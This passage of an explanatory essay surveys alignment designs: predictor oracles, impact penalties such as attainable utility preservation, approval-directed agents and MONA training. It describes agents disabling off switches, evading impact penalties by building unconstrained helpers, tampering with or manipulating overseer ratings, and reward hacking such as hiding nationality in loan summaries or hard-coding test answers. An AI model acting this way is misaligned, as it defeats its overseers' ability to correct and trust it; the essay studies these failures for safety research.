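where Q is the predictor's estimate. In the bank example, both 0.1 and 0.95 pass this test. The predictor only reports what would happen in each case, and a separate program chooses between them by rules that people can inspect. In other cases no forecast passes, and the program then publishes one that comes close. The choice that an ordinary oracle might make silently becomes a visible decision, but someone still has to write good rules. A rule that picked the forecast with the lowest expected error would choose 0.95.

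The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Among predictors equally far from the ideal one, some share is dangerous before training. R is the largest such share at any distance, and C is the most that training can multiply it. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and his co-authors argue that R is tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions to cause a disaster. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordinated underestimation. They don't measure either number, and the theorem is reassuring only if R and C are as small as they argue.

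Bengio and colleagues accept that something inside the network could steer its most important answers while giving coherent explanations. They think their training method makes this unlikely but don't claim to have solved the problem. The guarantee also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, several predictors that interact, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The design is also incomplete. For example, they state what the data-labeling step must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

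One proposed use of the Scientist AI is to check what agents do. The combined system is then an agent, even if the Scientist AI is not. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an agent proposes installing a software patch and the Scientist AI, acting as a predictor, estimates what could go wrong. The paper recommends combining the predictor with independent checks and controls on the rest of the system.

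### Why people build agents anyway

People may prefer agents even if oracles work as intended. The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be both more useful and more intelligent than tools.

The argument about usefulness starts from the time lost by keeping people involved. Suppose a planning tool takes a minute to find a route and a dispatcher takes another minute to approve it. Even an infinitely fast tool can only halve the total time, so the faster the tool gets, the more the company gains by removing the dispatcher. People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern says that from around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games in chess tournaments where people played together with computers. Karnofsky expected most software to keep making suggestions, but Yudkowsky had already pointed out that most software acts without a person's approval,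 as when a computer moves data around its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix.

The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more if it can act. It can choose which data to study, run the most informative experiment next, and stop when it has learned enough. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose to only answer questions.

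Gwern notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares only performance, so an agent that is slightly more accurate and far more dangerous counts as better. Many of Gwern's examples of useful "actions" take place inside a computation, such as deciding which part of an image to examine more closely. An oracle can do that and still only answer questions. It can also get some of the benefits of experiments, because the Scientist AI could suggest the most informative ones for people to carry out. The argument about usefulness is stronger, because an oracle can't do its user's work for them.

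This prediction has mostly come true. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how AI companies set out to build agents because users wanted them and investors were enthusiastic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft and Google promoted agents at their 2025 conferences. By late 2026 the strongest models routinely worked as agents, including on software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

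*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* treats Karnofsky's view, that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, as a testable forecast. The forecast was half right. Chatbots with a wide range of abilities came first, and for a while they mostly answered questions, so general ability did not require an agent that acts by itself. But tools did not remain the default, as companies trained similar models for longer tasks and connected them to software that carries out their decisions.

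Engineers turned chatbots into agents, and customers paid for the agents. In the collapse argument's terms, this is selection, and it would have happened even if every chatbot had been indifferent to what it became. It is therefore weak evidence about whether an oracle that nobody turns into an agent will try to influence people. That depends on the oracle's objective and on what it learned in training. Karnofsky drew a practical conclusion from the same distinction in 2012. If people race to build agents for the sake of power, he argued, the remedy is security measures that stop them from launching unsafe ones.

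## Does an impact penalty survive an agent that optimizes against it?

An impact penalty restrains a capable agent only if every plan with large side effects gets a large penalty, and nobody has yet found a penalty with that property. An agent with an impact penalty is a maximizer by design, and it chooses the option with the highest reward minus a weighted penalty for changing the world. The objection is that it will therefore find plans with a large impact but a low penalty, and behave much as it would have without the penalty.

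### The parts of a penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give two examples of what a penalty should do. A robot crossing a room can break a vase on the shortest path or take slightly longer and walk round it. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Both kinds of damage are irreversible, so a strict rule against irreversible changes would protect the vase but prevent the omelette. A penalty is more flexible. At each step, the agent receives

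reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world that designers compare against, the deviation measure *d* is how far the current state differs from it, and β is the penalty's weight. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large gain from making the omelette.

There are three common baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
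- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing at its last step.

One simple deviation measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But this gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed *relative reachability*, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

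d(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(*s′*; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is the baseline, and the sum covers every *x* in S, the set of all states. In the simplest version, R(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a corridor has four squares, with a robot on square 1 and a crate on square 2. The robot can push the crate to the right, but can't pull it or get past it. At the start, the robot can reach all six possible arrangements of robot and crate. After one push, it can no longer restore the original arrangement, so the penalty is 1/6. After a second push, the crate is stuck at the end and the robot can reach only three arrangements, so the penalty is 3/6. If the robot gets 10 points for stopping after one push and 11 for stopping after two, minus β times the final penalty, it makes the second push only if β is below 3.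 If β is above 60, it doesn't move at all.

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, measures what the agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward it could expect for goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best, and ∅ means doing nothing:

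penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

AUP reward = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

In the corridor, suppose one auxiliary goal is to have the crate on square 2 and the other is to have it on square 4, and each is worth 1 whenever it is met. The first push lowers the attainable value of the first goal from 1 to 0 and leaves the second at 1, so the penalty before scaling is 1. Dividing by the total, which is 2, and multiplying by λ gives a deduction of λ/2 for the push.

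The auxiliary goals can be random because many goals depend on the same things. For example, spilling paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and the designers' real goal is probably one of them even if they forgot to mention the floor.

### Penalties that cause damage

A badly chosen baseline can make an agent more destructive than it would be with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The robot only has to reach a goal square, and touching the dish doesn't help it get there sooner. But when the baseline is the starting state, an eaten dish counts as an irreversible change, so the robot takes the dish off the belt. On a scale from 0 (unwanted behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour), robots without a penalty scored 0.8. Robots penalized against this baseline scored 0,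 whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility.

The inaction baseline solves that problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it causes another. In a second test, a vase is about to fall off a belt, and the robot earns a reward for rescuing it. Since the vase would have broken without the robot, an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the robot keeps incurring a penalty. Under several versions of the penalty, the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A delivery robot could have the same reason to hand over a parcel and then take it away.

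The stepwise baseline avoids both failures by penalizing each action once, when the agent takes it. But alone it misses delayed effects. A vase that the robot has just put on a conveyor belt is still intact, and by the time it falls, the baseline already includes the fall. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use *inaction rollouts*, which compare what would happen later if the agent took the action and then did nothing with what would happen if it did nothing from the start.

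Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent gets no extra penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that the agent may conclude that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses to discourage the agent from resisting shutdown. If people are about to switch an agent off, disabling the switch raises its ability to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. AUP needs a rollout here too, because a one-step comparison understates the gain. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 point per step, and people will switch the agent off in two steps. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so a one-step comparison makes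 disabling it now look like a gain of only 1 point. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the full gain is 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

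| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, no rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
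| AUP, stepwise baseline with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

In these tests the agents used 30 random auxiliary goals, though five were enough in the crate test. The penalty weight λ had an upper limit. Finishing the task ended the episode and with it the agent's ability to achieve anything else, so the agent earned 1 − λ for finishing. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished.

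### The helper

These agents worked alone. Armstrong asked what an impact-penalized agent would do if it could build another agent. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, an agent gets a reward when any robot reaches a blue button, and a penalty for changes in how easily the agent itself could reach a red button. The red button stands for some power that the designers don't want the agent to have.

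Suppose that an agent *n* steps from the red button has an ability of 0.9ⁿ, and that the penalty covers only increases over the inaction baseline. The agent starts eight steps away, with an ability of 0.43. A short corridor to the blue button passes right beside the red one, where the agent's ability would be 0.9, so it would be penalized for an increase of 0.47. A long corridor never comes closer than eight steps to the red button. If the penalty's weight is large, the agent takes the long corridor, as its designers intended.

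Now suppose the agent can build a helper. It programs the helper to go down the short corridor, switches it on and stays put. The helper passes the red button and reaches the blue one. The agent is still eight steps from the red button, so its measured ability is still 0.43 and it gets no penalty.

This works only if the agent gives up control of the helper. If the helper would obey a shout of "go south!", the agent's own ability would rise to 0.9. The designers could try to count the helper's abilities too, but they would first need a way to recognize helpers. A boulder rolling down the corridor would do the same job, and it is hard to define what a boulder could have done instead.

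A satisficer may build a helper because its rule allows it to. An impact-penalized agent can have a positive reason to build one, because the penalty reduces the agent's score for doing the work itself.

The stepwise baseline is even easier to evade. The agent programs its helper to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction. Switching the helper on incurs no penalty, because the agent's route to the red button is as short as before and the helper won't act soon enough to block it. The agent then does nothing, which this baseline never penalizes, even once the helper starts acting.

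In general, the penalty depends on what the agent *could* do if it pursued the auxiliary goals, but the agent never pursues them. It can therefore restrict its future actions to keep its measured ability to achieve those goals constant, without hindering its real plan. It may not need a helper to do this. For example, an agent that makes itself unable to turn while walking can go straight past the red button without ever gaining the ability to press it.

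A larger weight doesn't help. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, proved that a large enough weight makes an agent of this kind always take its safe default action, provided that every other action has a penalty above zero. To deter an action, the weight must be at least

(utility of the action − utility of the default) / penalty for the action

If an action gains the agent 10 points and has an impact penalty of 0.5, the penalty needs a weight of 20 to cancel the gain. If the agent finds a way to do it with a penalty of 0.001, the weight has to be 10,000. A weight that large would probably also rule out most useful work, and no weight is enough if the penalty is zero.

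### Attempts to close the loophole

The trick is harder if the designers use rollouts, which compare futures in which the agent follows a fixed policy for several turns. The agent can program its helper to preserve the agent's measured ability while the agent follows that policy, and to act without restriction once the agent does anything else. This fails if the fixed policy is to do nothing, because the agent really is doing nothing and the helper can't distinguish the imagined case from the real one. The helper then has to obey some limits permanently, but they are weaker than the original ones, because the penalty was meant to stop the agent from gaining the *power* to affect the auxiliary goals, and the helper only has to avoid actually affecting them.

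Penalties for losing abilities are harder to evade. If the agent gives its only pair of legs to the helper, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized. It can avoid this by building a helper that would go to the button if ordered to, but then it really has kept the ability. Armstrong therefore concluded that helpers undermine AUP, which was meant to limit an agent's power, much more than relative reachability, which was meant to preserve its options. When the penalty covers both gains and losses, the agent needs some control over the helper, but not too much. Armstrong compared this to carrying very little cash but keeping a bank card.

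A commenter on Armstrong's post considered removing the comparison with inaction, so that the agent would be penalized whenever anyone's actions made an auxiliary goal easier to achieve. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at achieving that goal, since the formula treats people and helpers the same way. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a related problem, that AUP protects the agent's own options. It proposes instead to put the person the agent looks after first, as a constraint within which the agent must pursue its objective.

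Designers could also use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. An agent seeks power so that it can do its task better, and it can't get better at the task while its measured ability at that task stays the same. But the agent can still exploit the timing of the comparison. Suppose it programs the helper so that, if finished on schedule, the helper holds the agent back for one turn, and if finished a turn late, it starts work at once. At every step, carrying on and pausing lead to the same expected result, so building the helper incurs no penalty. Once the helper exists, the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty for that either.

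Offsetting and interference disappeared when researchers changed the baseline, so a better formula may also rule out helpers. But the loophole has survived several changes, and it comes from measuring what the agent could do, which is the central idea of AUP. The argument assumes a very capable agent that understands how the designers calculate its penalty and can build a reliable helper. In a large world with many auxiliary goals, the helper would have to satisfy many conditions at once. Armstrong expected a sufficiently intelligent agent to manage this, and pointed out that the helper only has to reduce the penalty.

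### What the experiments tested

The largest early test of AUP used SafeLife, a set of game levels that Wainwright and Eckersley based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have, so one careless move can destroy a whole pattern. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but a separate score records how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent.

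Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps, trained a small network to summarize what it saw as one number, and made that number the auxiliary reward. They then compared the agent with one trained in the same way without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward |
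|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns near random sources of new cells | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | similar |

They also tried a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It prevented more side effects than AUP on two of the tasks, but the agent earned less reward, and near the random sources it usually wandered and earned none. As AUP's penalty weight λ rose above 0.5, its agent eventually stopped moving.

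These were good results for 2020, and they show that a penalty can reduce accidental damage without a list of things to avoid. They don't test the objection, because none of these agents could build a helper or reason about how its penalty worked.

More recently, Overman and Bayati applied a penalty derived from AUP to a language-model agent in a text adventure game. The penalty, based on scores from weaker models, cut the agent's rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% at about the same reward. Their method adjusts the penalty's weight after each observed violation, so they don't consider it well suited to very rare catastrophes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses the stepwise baseline, but penalizes only changes for the worse. In the 2019 gridworlds, an agent penalized only for losses disabled its off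 switch.

Two benchmarks from late 2026 measure how often current agents cause side effects, though neither tests an impact penalty. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and did something unauthorized in 15.2%. A typical mistake was forwarding one of two emails with the same subject without asking which one the user meant. Relative reachability might barely penalize this, because forwarding the wrong email closes off few options for the agent.

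Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 150 harmless requests in *VeriHarm-Bench*. The agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the specific harm being tested for. In one task, the user wanted a script that would append one file's contents to another without duplicating them if it ran again. The agent met this requirement by emptying the first file. The benchmark contains only tasks in which a weaker model had already caused harm, so 37.0% is not an estimate for ordinary work. The failures look like carelessness, the kind of failure an impact penalty would be most likely to reduce.

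### Trying too hard to have no impact

An agent can also cause trouble by trying too hard to minimize its penalty. *Mild optimization* points out that an AI told to paint one car pink with as little impact as possible would try as hard as it could to reduce its impact to zero. Once the car is painted, it might search through bizarre plans to lower the twentieth decimal place of the penalty. This search is also extreme optimization, and it is likely to find any flaw in the impact measure, even a subtle one.

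A proxy is a reward function that only approximates what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. An agent with limited enough capabilities can improve on the present state of affairs by maximizing the same proxy. A reward minus an impact penalty is also a proxy, so the penalty prevents the catastrophe only if it violates one of the theorem's assumptions or supplies the missing information.

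*Mild optimization* therefore proposes combining a small goal that the agent can clearly achieve, a penalty for impact, and a limit on how hard the agent tries at both. The agent would paint the car, get the impact fairly low and stop. One way to do this would be a quantilizer that ranked plans by reward minus penalty. Even if the highest-scoring plan were to build a helper that evades the penalty, a quantilizer making a single choice would rarely pick it, provided the plan was rare enough in the base distribution.

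The combination suits modest jobs like painting a car. But curing a common disease would change millions of lives, so a measure that counts all change would rank it among the worst things an agent could do.

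## Is an approval-directed agent just a maximizer of approval?

An approval-directed agent always takes the action with the highest predicted rating, so it does maximize something. But the rating is the overseer's present judgement of the action, so the agent gains nothing by changing what the overseer will think later. The distinction between present and later approval is clear in theory but hard to preserve in a system that learns from real ratings.

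### Christiano's rule

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the design in a 2014 essay that is now online as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. A person called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and then takes

the action *a* with the highest E[H(*a*)]

where H(*a*) is Hugh's considered rating of *a*, from 0 to 1. Christiano imagined a program that goes through the actions one by one. For each, it asks a question-answering system what Hugh would say if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

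Readers have pointed out that an approval-directed agent still searches for the highest score. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* records the suspicion that such agents are goal-directed after all and would have the usual problems, including a motive to trick the overseer.

The ratings are usually hypothetical. Many agents can predict what Hugh would say without consulting him, and the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second. But Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits the quality of its decisions. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best ones.

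### Two ways to maximize approval

Suppose the delivery robot's overseer is a manager who rates its work every evening. Today the robot can do its round honestly or tamper with the tracking software so that all its later rounds look perfect. The manager would rate an honest round 0.8 and the tampering 0.

| Action today | Manager's considered rating of the action | Total of the ratings she would enter over ten days |
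|---|---|---|
| Honest round | 0.8 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 |
| Tampering | 0 | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 |

A robot that follows Christiano's rule compares the ratings in the middle column and does its round. If it instead treated approval as a result to bring about, it would compare the totals in the last column and tamper, even though it would expect a 0 tonight.

Looking further ahead is only part of what makes the second robot different. Suppose the tampering took effect at once, so that the manager saw a perfect round tonight and entered a 1. A myopic robot that counted only tonight's rating would then tamper too, because 1 is more than 0.8. A robot following Christiano's rule still wouldn't, because the rule depends on what the manager would say if she knew about the tampering.

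Steven Byrnes explains this distinction in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) with a comparison he credits to Abram Demski. An agent that maximizes the output of its own utility function may edit the function so that it always returns a high number. Designers can prevent this by having the agent judge every plan, including the plan to edit, by its current function. Christiano's rule does the same with a human judge, so the agent judges the plan "brainwash Hugh" by what Hugh thinks of it before any brainwashing.

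Byrnes suggests that human pride sometimes works this way. Someone who is proud of being honest, and who admires a friend for valuing honesty, usually won't trick that friend into thinking them honest. The trick would win approval later, but the person can already imagine the friend disapproving of it. Byrnes takes this as evidence that the rule is compatible with high intelligence, though he has no plan yet for building it into an AI. A commenter worried that imagined approval could drift away from what is good, with nothing to correct it.

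### Learning to want the ratings

An agent that learns from ratings might come to follow either rule. As long as it has no chance to tamper, both rules can lead to the same behaviour and ratings, so training does not favour either one. Christiano raised this problem himself, writing that an agent that maximizes reported approval in tests need not do so elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably maximize their reproductive fitness.

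He replied that every attempt to give an AI a particular goal faces the same problem. In 2014 he also thought that developers who searched for well-behaved systems, with little control over how they worked inside, would struggle to find approval-directed ones. He later changed his mind and thought such methods probably could produce them. His reply is fair as a comparison with other designs, but he concedes that the rule doesn't ensure a trained system will follow it.

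Christiano also argued that mistakes about approval tend to be harmless. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, works half-heartedly and Hugh soon notices. Arbital's *Act based agents* adds that an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that a user wouldn't approve of being killed. This is a good argument about agents that misunderstand their overseer, but it doesn't apply to an agent that wants the ratings themselves, because that agent may know what its overseer would object to and do it anyway.

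Even an agent that only predicts ratings can end up tampering with them if it learns from ratings that people enter after it acts. Suppose the robot predicts that it will steal the manager's rating terminal and enter a 1 for the theft. The theft then has the highest predicted rating, so the robot commits it, enters the 1 and makes its prediction come true. The oracle that caused a bank to collapse also had to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. One remedy is to make each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control, so that the manager can step in partway.

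### Searching for the overseer's mistakes

Predicting Hugh's considered judgement is safe only if that judgement is good. Suppose one action in a million is harmful but would mistakenly get a perfect score from him. If Arthur compares ten actions, there is about a 1 in 100,000 chance that they include such an action. If it compares ten million, about ten of these harmful actions will be at the top of the list. One reader of Christiano's essay imagined a computer that tests every possible action on an exact simulation of Hugh. The search would eventually find a description that brainwashes the simulated Hugh into approving.

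One of the replies that IssaRice attributes to Christiano is that the size of an action matters. A whole plan can win because its description is manipulative, but if Arthur compares single steps, each step towards the manipulation has to win Hugh's approval separately. This depends on what counts as a single step, and Christiano has sometimes treated something as broad as "help me stay in control" as one action.

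Christiano also wants the overseer, Hugh, to be much smarter than the agent. Hugh could have assistants, powerful computers and advice from earlier approval-directed agents, and each new agent could help oversee a slightly more capable successor. Christiano developed this idea into a research programme called iterated distillation and amplification, the "IDA" in Byrnes's title. Byrnes doubts that its algorithms would work very well.

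The most interesting reply is that Arthur can also use Hugh's approval to decide how to search. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for actions that exploit his mistakes, so an agent whose internal decisions are approval-directed wouldn't run one. But if Arthur compares a great many actions, he could still come across one that Hugh misjudges by accident. A reader also objected that this only moves the problem, since Hugh might misjudge ways of searching too.

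Limiting optimization would help here. If Arthur were a quantilizer that ranked actions by predicted approval, the usual cap on how much it can raise an action's probability would keep it from taking misjudged actions often, as long as those actions were very rare in its base distribution.

### Goals inside the system

Arthur may have to plan in order to predict what Hugh would approve of. It might run a calculation because the result will improve its prediction, in which case part of the system is pursuing a goal. IssaRice describes a worse possibility, in which the best way to predict Hugh involves creating goal-directed agents inside the system, and these eventually overpower the approval-directed layer around them.

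Christiano again answers by applying the rule inside the system. Arthur would run the calculation because Hugh would rate that decision highly. Arthur can't choose every step this way, because working out what Hugh would say takes calculation too. At the lowest level, Arthur carries out instructions that a programmer wrote or follows habits that training has produced. Christiano points out that goal-directed systems also don't consult their goals every time they move a number from one part of memory to another.

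This shows that the design isn't circular, but not whether anyone could build a capable system this way. Christiano thought that was probably the most important open question about the proposal and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI develops. Byrnes adds that an AI inventing new technology may consider ideas its overseer has never heard of, and a model of the overseer can't evaluate an idea that the overseer doesn't understand.

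### What the overseer passes on

According to Christiano, Hugh, the overseer, should rate an action more highly if he expects it to have better consequences. An overseer with a goal can therefore pass that goal on to the agent. If the manager cared only about parcels and believed that disabling the off switch would deliver more of them, she would give that action the highest rating and the robot would disable its switch. The robot would then behave much like a parcel maximizer, within the limits of her judgement.

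Most people wouldn't rate actions so narrowly, and a manager who understood what the robot was about to do would probably disapprove. The objection is stronger if the company replaces her with software that scores actions only by expected deliveries, because the robot would then take whatever action scored highest, regardless of its other effects.

A sensible overseer can also pass on a bad attitude to risk. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes Hugh knows whether the bridge is safe. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 for crossing safely, 0 for crossing a bridge that collapses and 0.995 for a detour, the detour has the higher expected rating, so Arthur takes it.

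Whether an approval-directed agent replaces itself also depends on its overseer. Arthur will rewrite itself as an unrestrained maximizer if and only if Hugh would rate that above the alternatives. Arbital describes approval-directed systems as inheriting their reflective stability, or instability, from their overseers. Christiano considers this an advantage because Hugh can approve of corrections to the agent's design, and even of handing over to a wiser overseer. But one reader noted that the new overseer might be a manipulator who had talked Hugh into giving up control.

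The overseer can even determine which decision theory the agent follows. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, worked this out for a version of Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box, or take both it and a second box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what is in the closed box, and gives these values:

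- closed box only: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

Causal decision theory takes the contents as fixed, so it always values both boxes at $1,000 more than one.

If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took and scores that choice by its evidential expected value, even an agent that follows causal decision theory will take one box, because its choice causes its score. But if the overseer waits to see how much money the agent gets and uses that amount as the score, the same agent will take both boxes. Oesterheld proved more generally that the overseer's decision theory determines the agent's choice when the score depends only on the action, and that the agent's own theory does when the overseer learns everything relevant by observing the world. The proofs cover single decisions and assume that the overseer knows everything the agent knows.

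If designers want to leave such judgements to the overseer, the overseer has to score actions before seeing their results. Oesterheld notes that Christiano considers this essential to approval-direction. But scoring actions this early makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning.

### Training on approval

The closest implemented relative of Christiano's rule is the training method in *MONA*, which a team at Google DeepMind published in 2025. One of the researchers traced the idea to Christiano. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to the rewards at that step and all later ones. MONA strengthens it according to

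r_I(*s*, *a*) + r_A(*s*, *a*)

where r_I is the immediate reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but its foresight comes from the overseer's estimates instead of from later rewards.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want by combining steps that don't work alone. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. An automatic judge rewarded the tests for being correct but didn't check whether they were thorough. The reward for the program depended on how many of those tests it passed, and counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests.

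Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.1, but the program then earns 1 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with 1.1 for easy tests and 0.7 for thorough ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits the first step with 0.1 in both cases, so it gives the model no reason to make the tests easier.

The researchers also proved a general version of this. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect its objective by changing that thing. An ordinary agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, the present reward and the overseer's approval.

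They compared the two methods in three settings:

| Task | Multi-step scheme | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program | Write tests that are easy to pass | Higher reward, worse programs | Lower reward, better programs |
| Summarize a loan application, then decide on it | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary | Near-perfect decisions, using nationality | About 70% correct, without nationality |
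| Push one box into a hole under a camera | Block the camera and push in two | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one box |

Both methods used the same rewards, so MONA had no extra information about which behaviour was bad. The researchers judged the programs by high-quality tests not used in training.

In the invented loan data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow 70% of the time. The model made its decision from its own summary, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality there. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's didn't change. The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, because the model still hid nationality in a run where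 the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

In the camera task, set on a small grid, the researchers varied how far ahead the agent optimized. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the overseer's estimates were less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons led to good work without hacking.

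Decoupled approval, an earlier method that Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, also tries to remove the incentive to tamper with feedback. The agent takes one action but asks for feedback on a second, independently drawn action, so an action that corrupts the feedback doesn't specifically raise its own rating.

### When approval depends on results

MONA works only if the overseer doesn't base approval on what actually happens. The researchers tested this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and using the result as the approval for that summary. This brought back the future rewards that MONA is meant to remove, and the model being trained soon learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, where the frozen copy picked it up.

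*MONA* describes a range of ways to construct approval. The safest is for overseers to ask whether an action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. This is also the most restrictive, so the researchers expect that overseers will often do better to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Traders in a prediction market would know more, but they might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward without telling anyone why. If the overseer waits for the final reward and derives approval from it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

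Christiano's original essay is less strict about this. It lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources that could help Hugh with his hypothetical ratings. If Arthur learned from ratings that Hugh made with hindsight, it could again earn approval by making the results look good.

### What MONA leaves open

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Chatbots that tell users what they want to hear have a similar fault, because one flattering reply is enough to get a good rating. Like the robot that counts only tonight's rating, a MONA agent has an incentive to make its present action look better than it is, because it learns from the rating the overseer actually gives, not the one the overseer would give with full understanding.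 The researchers argue that single steps are easier to check and can do less damage if developers make them small enough.

*MONA* doesn't promise that multi-step hacks will disappear. A series of steps that each look good to the overseer may happen to add up to a hack. As *MONA* also acknowledges, a trained agent's goals may differ from its reward, and the agent might take a single action that commits its future selves to those goals. Training doesn't reward that action, but it might still produce an agent that would take it.

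The method also has a drawback. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go-playing AI, made a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved of it in advance, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. The agent can still do more than copy people. If the approval for each action is an expert's expected future reward after that action, the researchers proved that a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. They still advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought people could monitor and correct in other ways.

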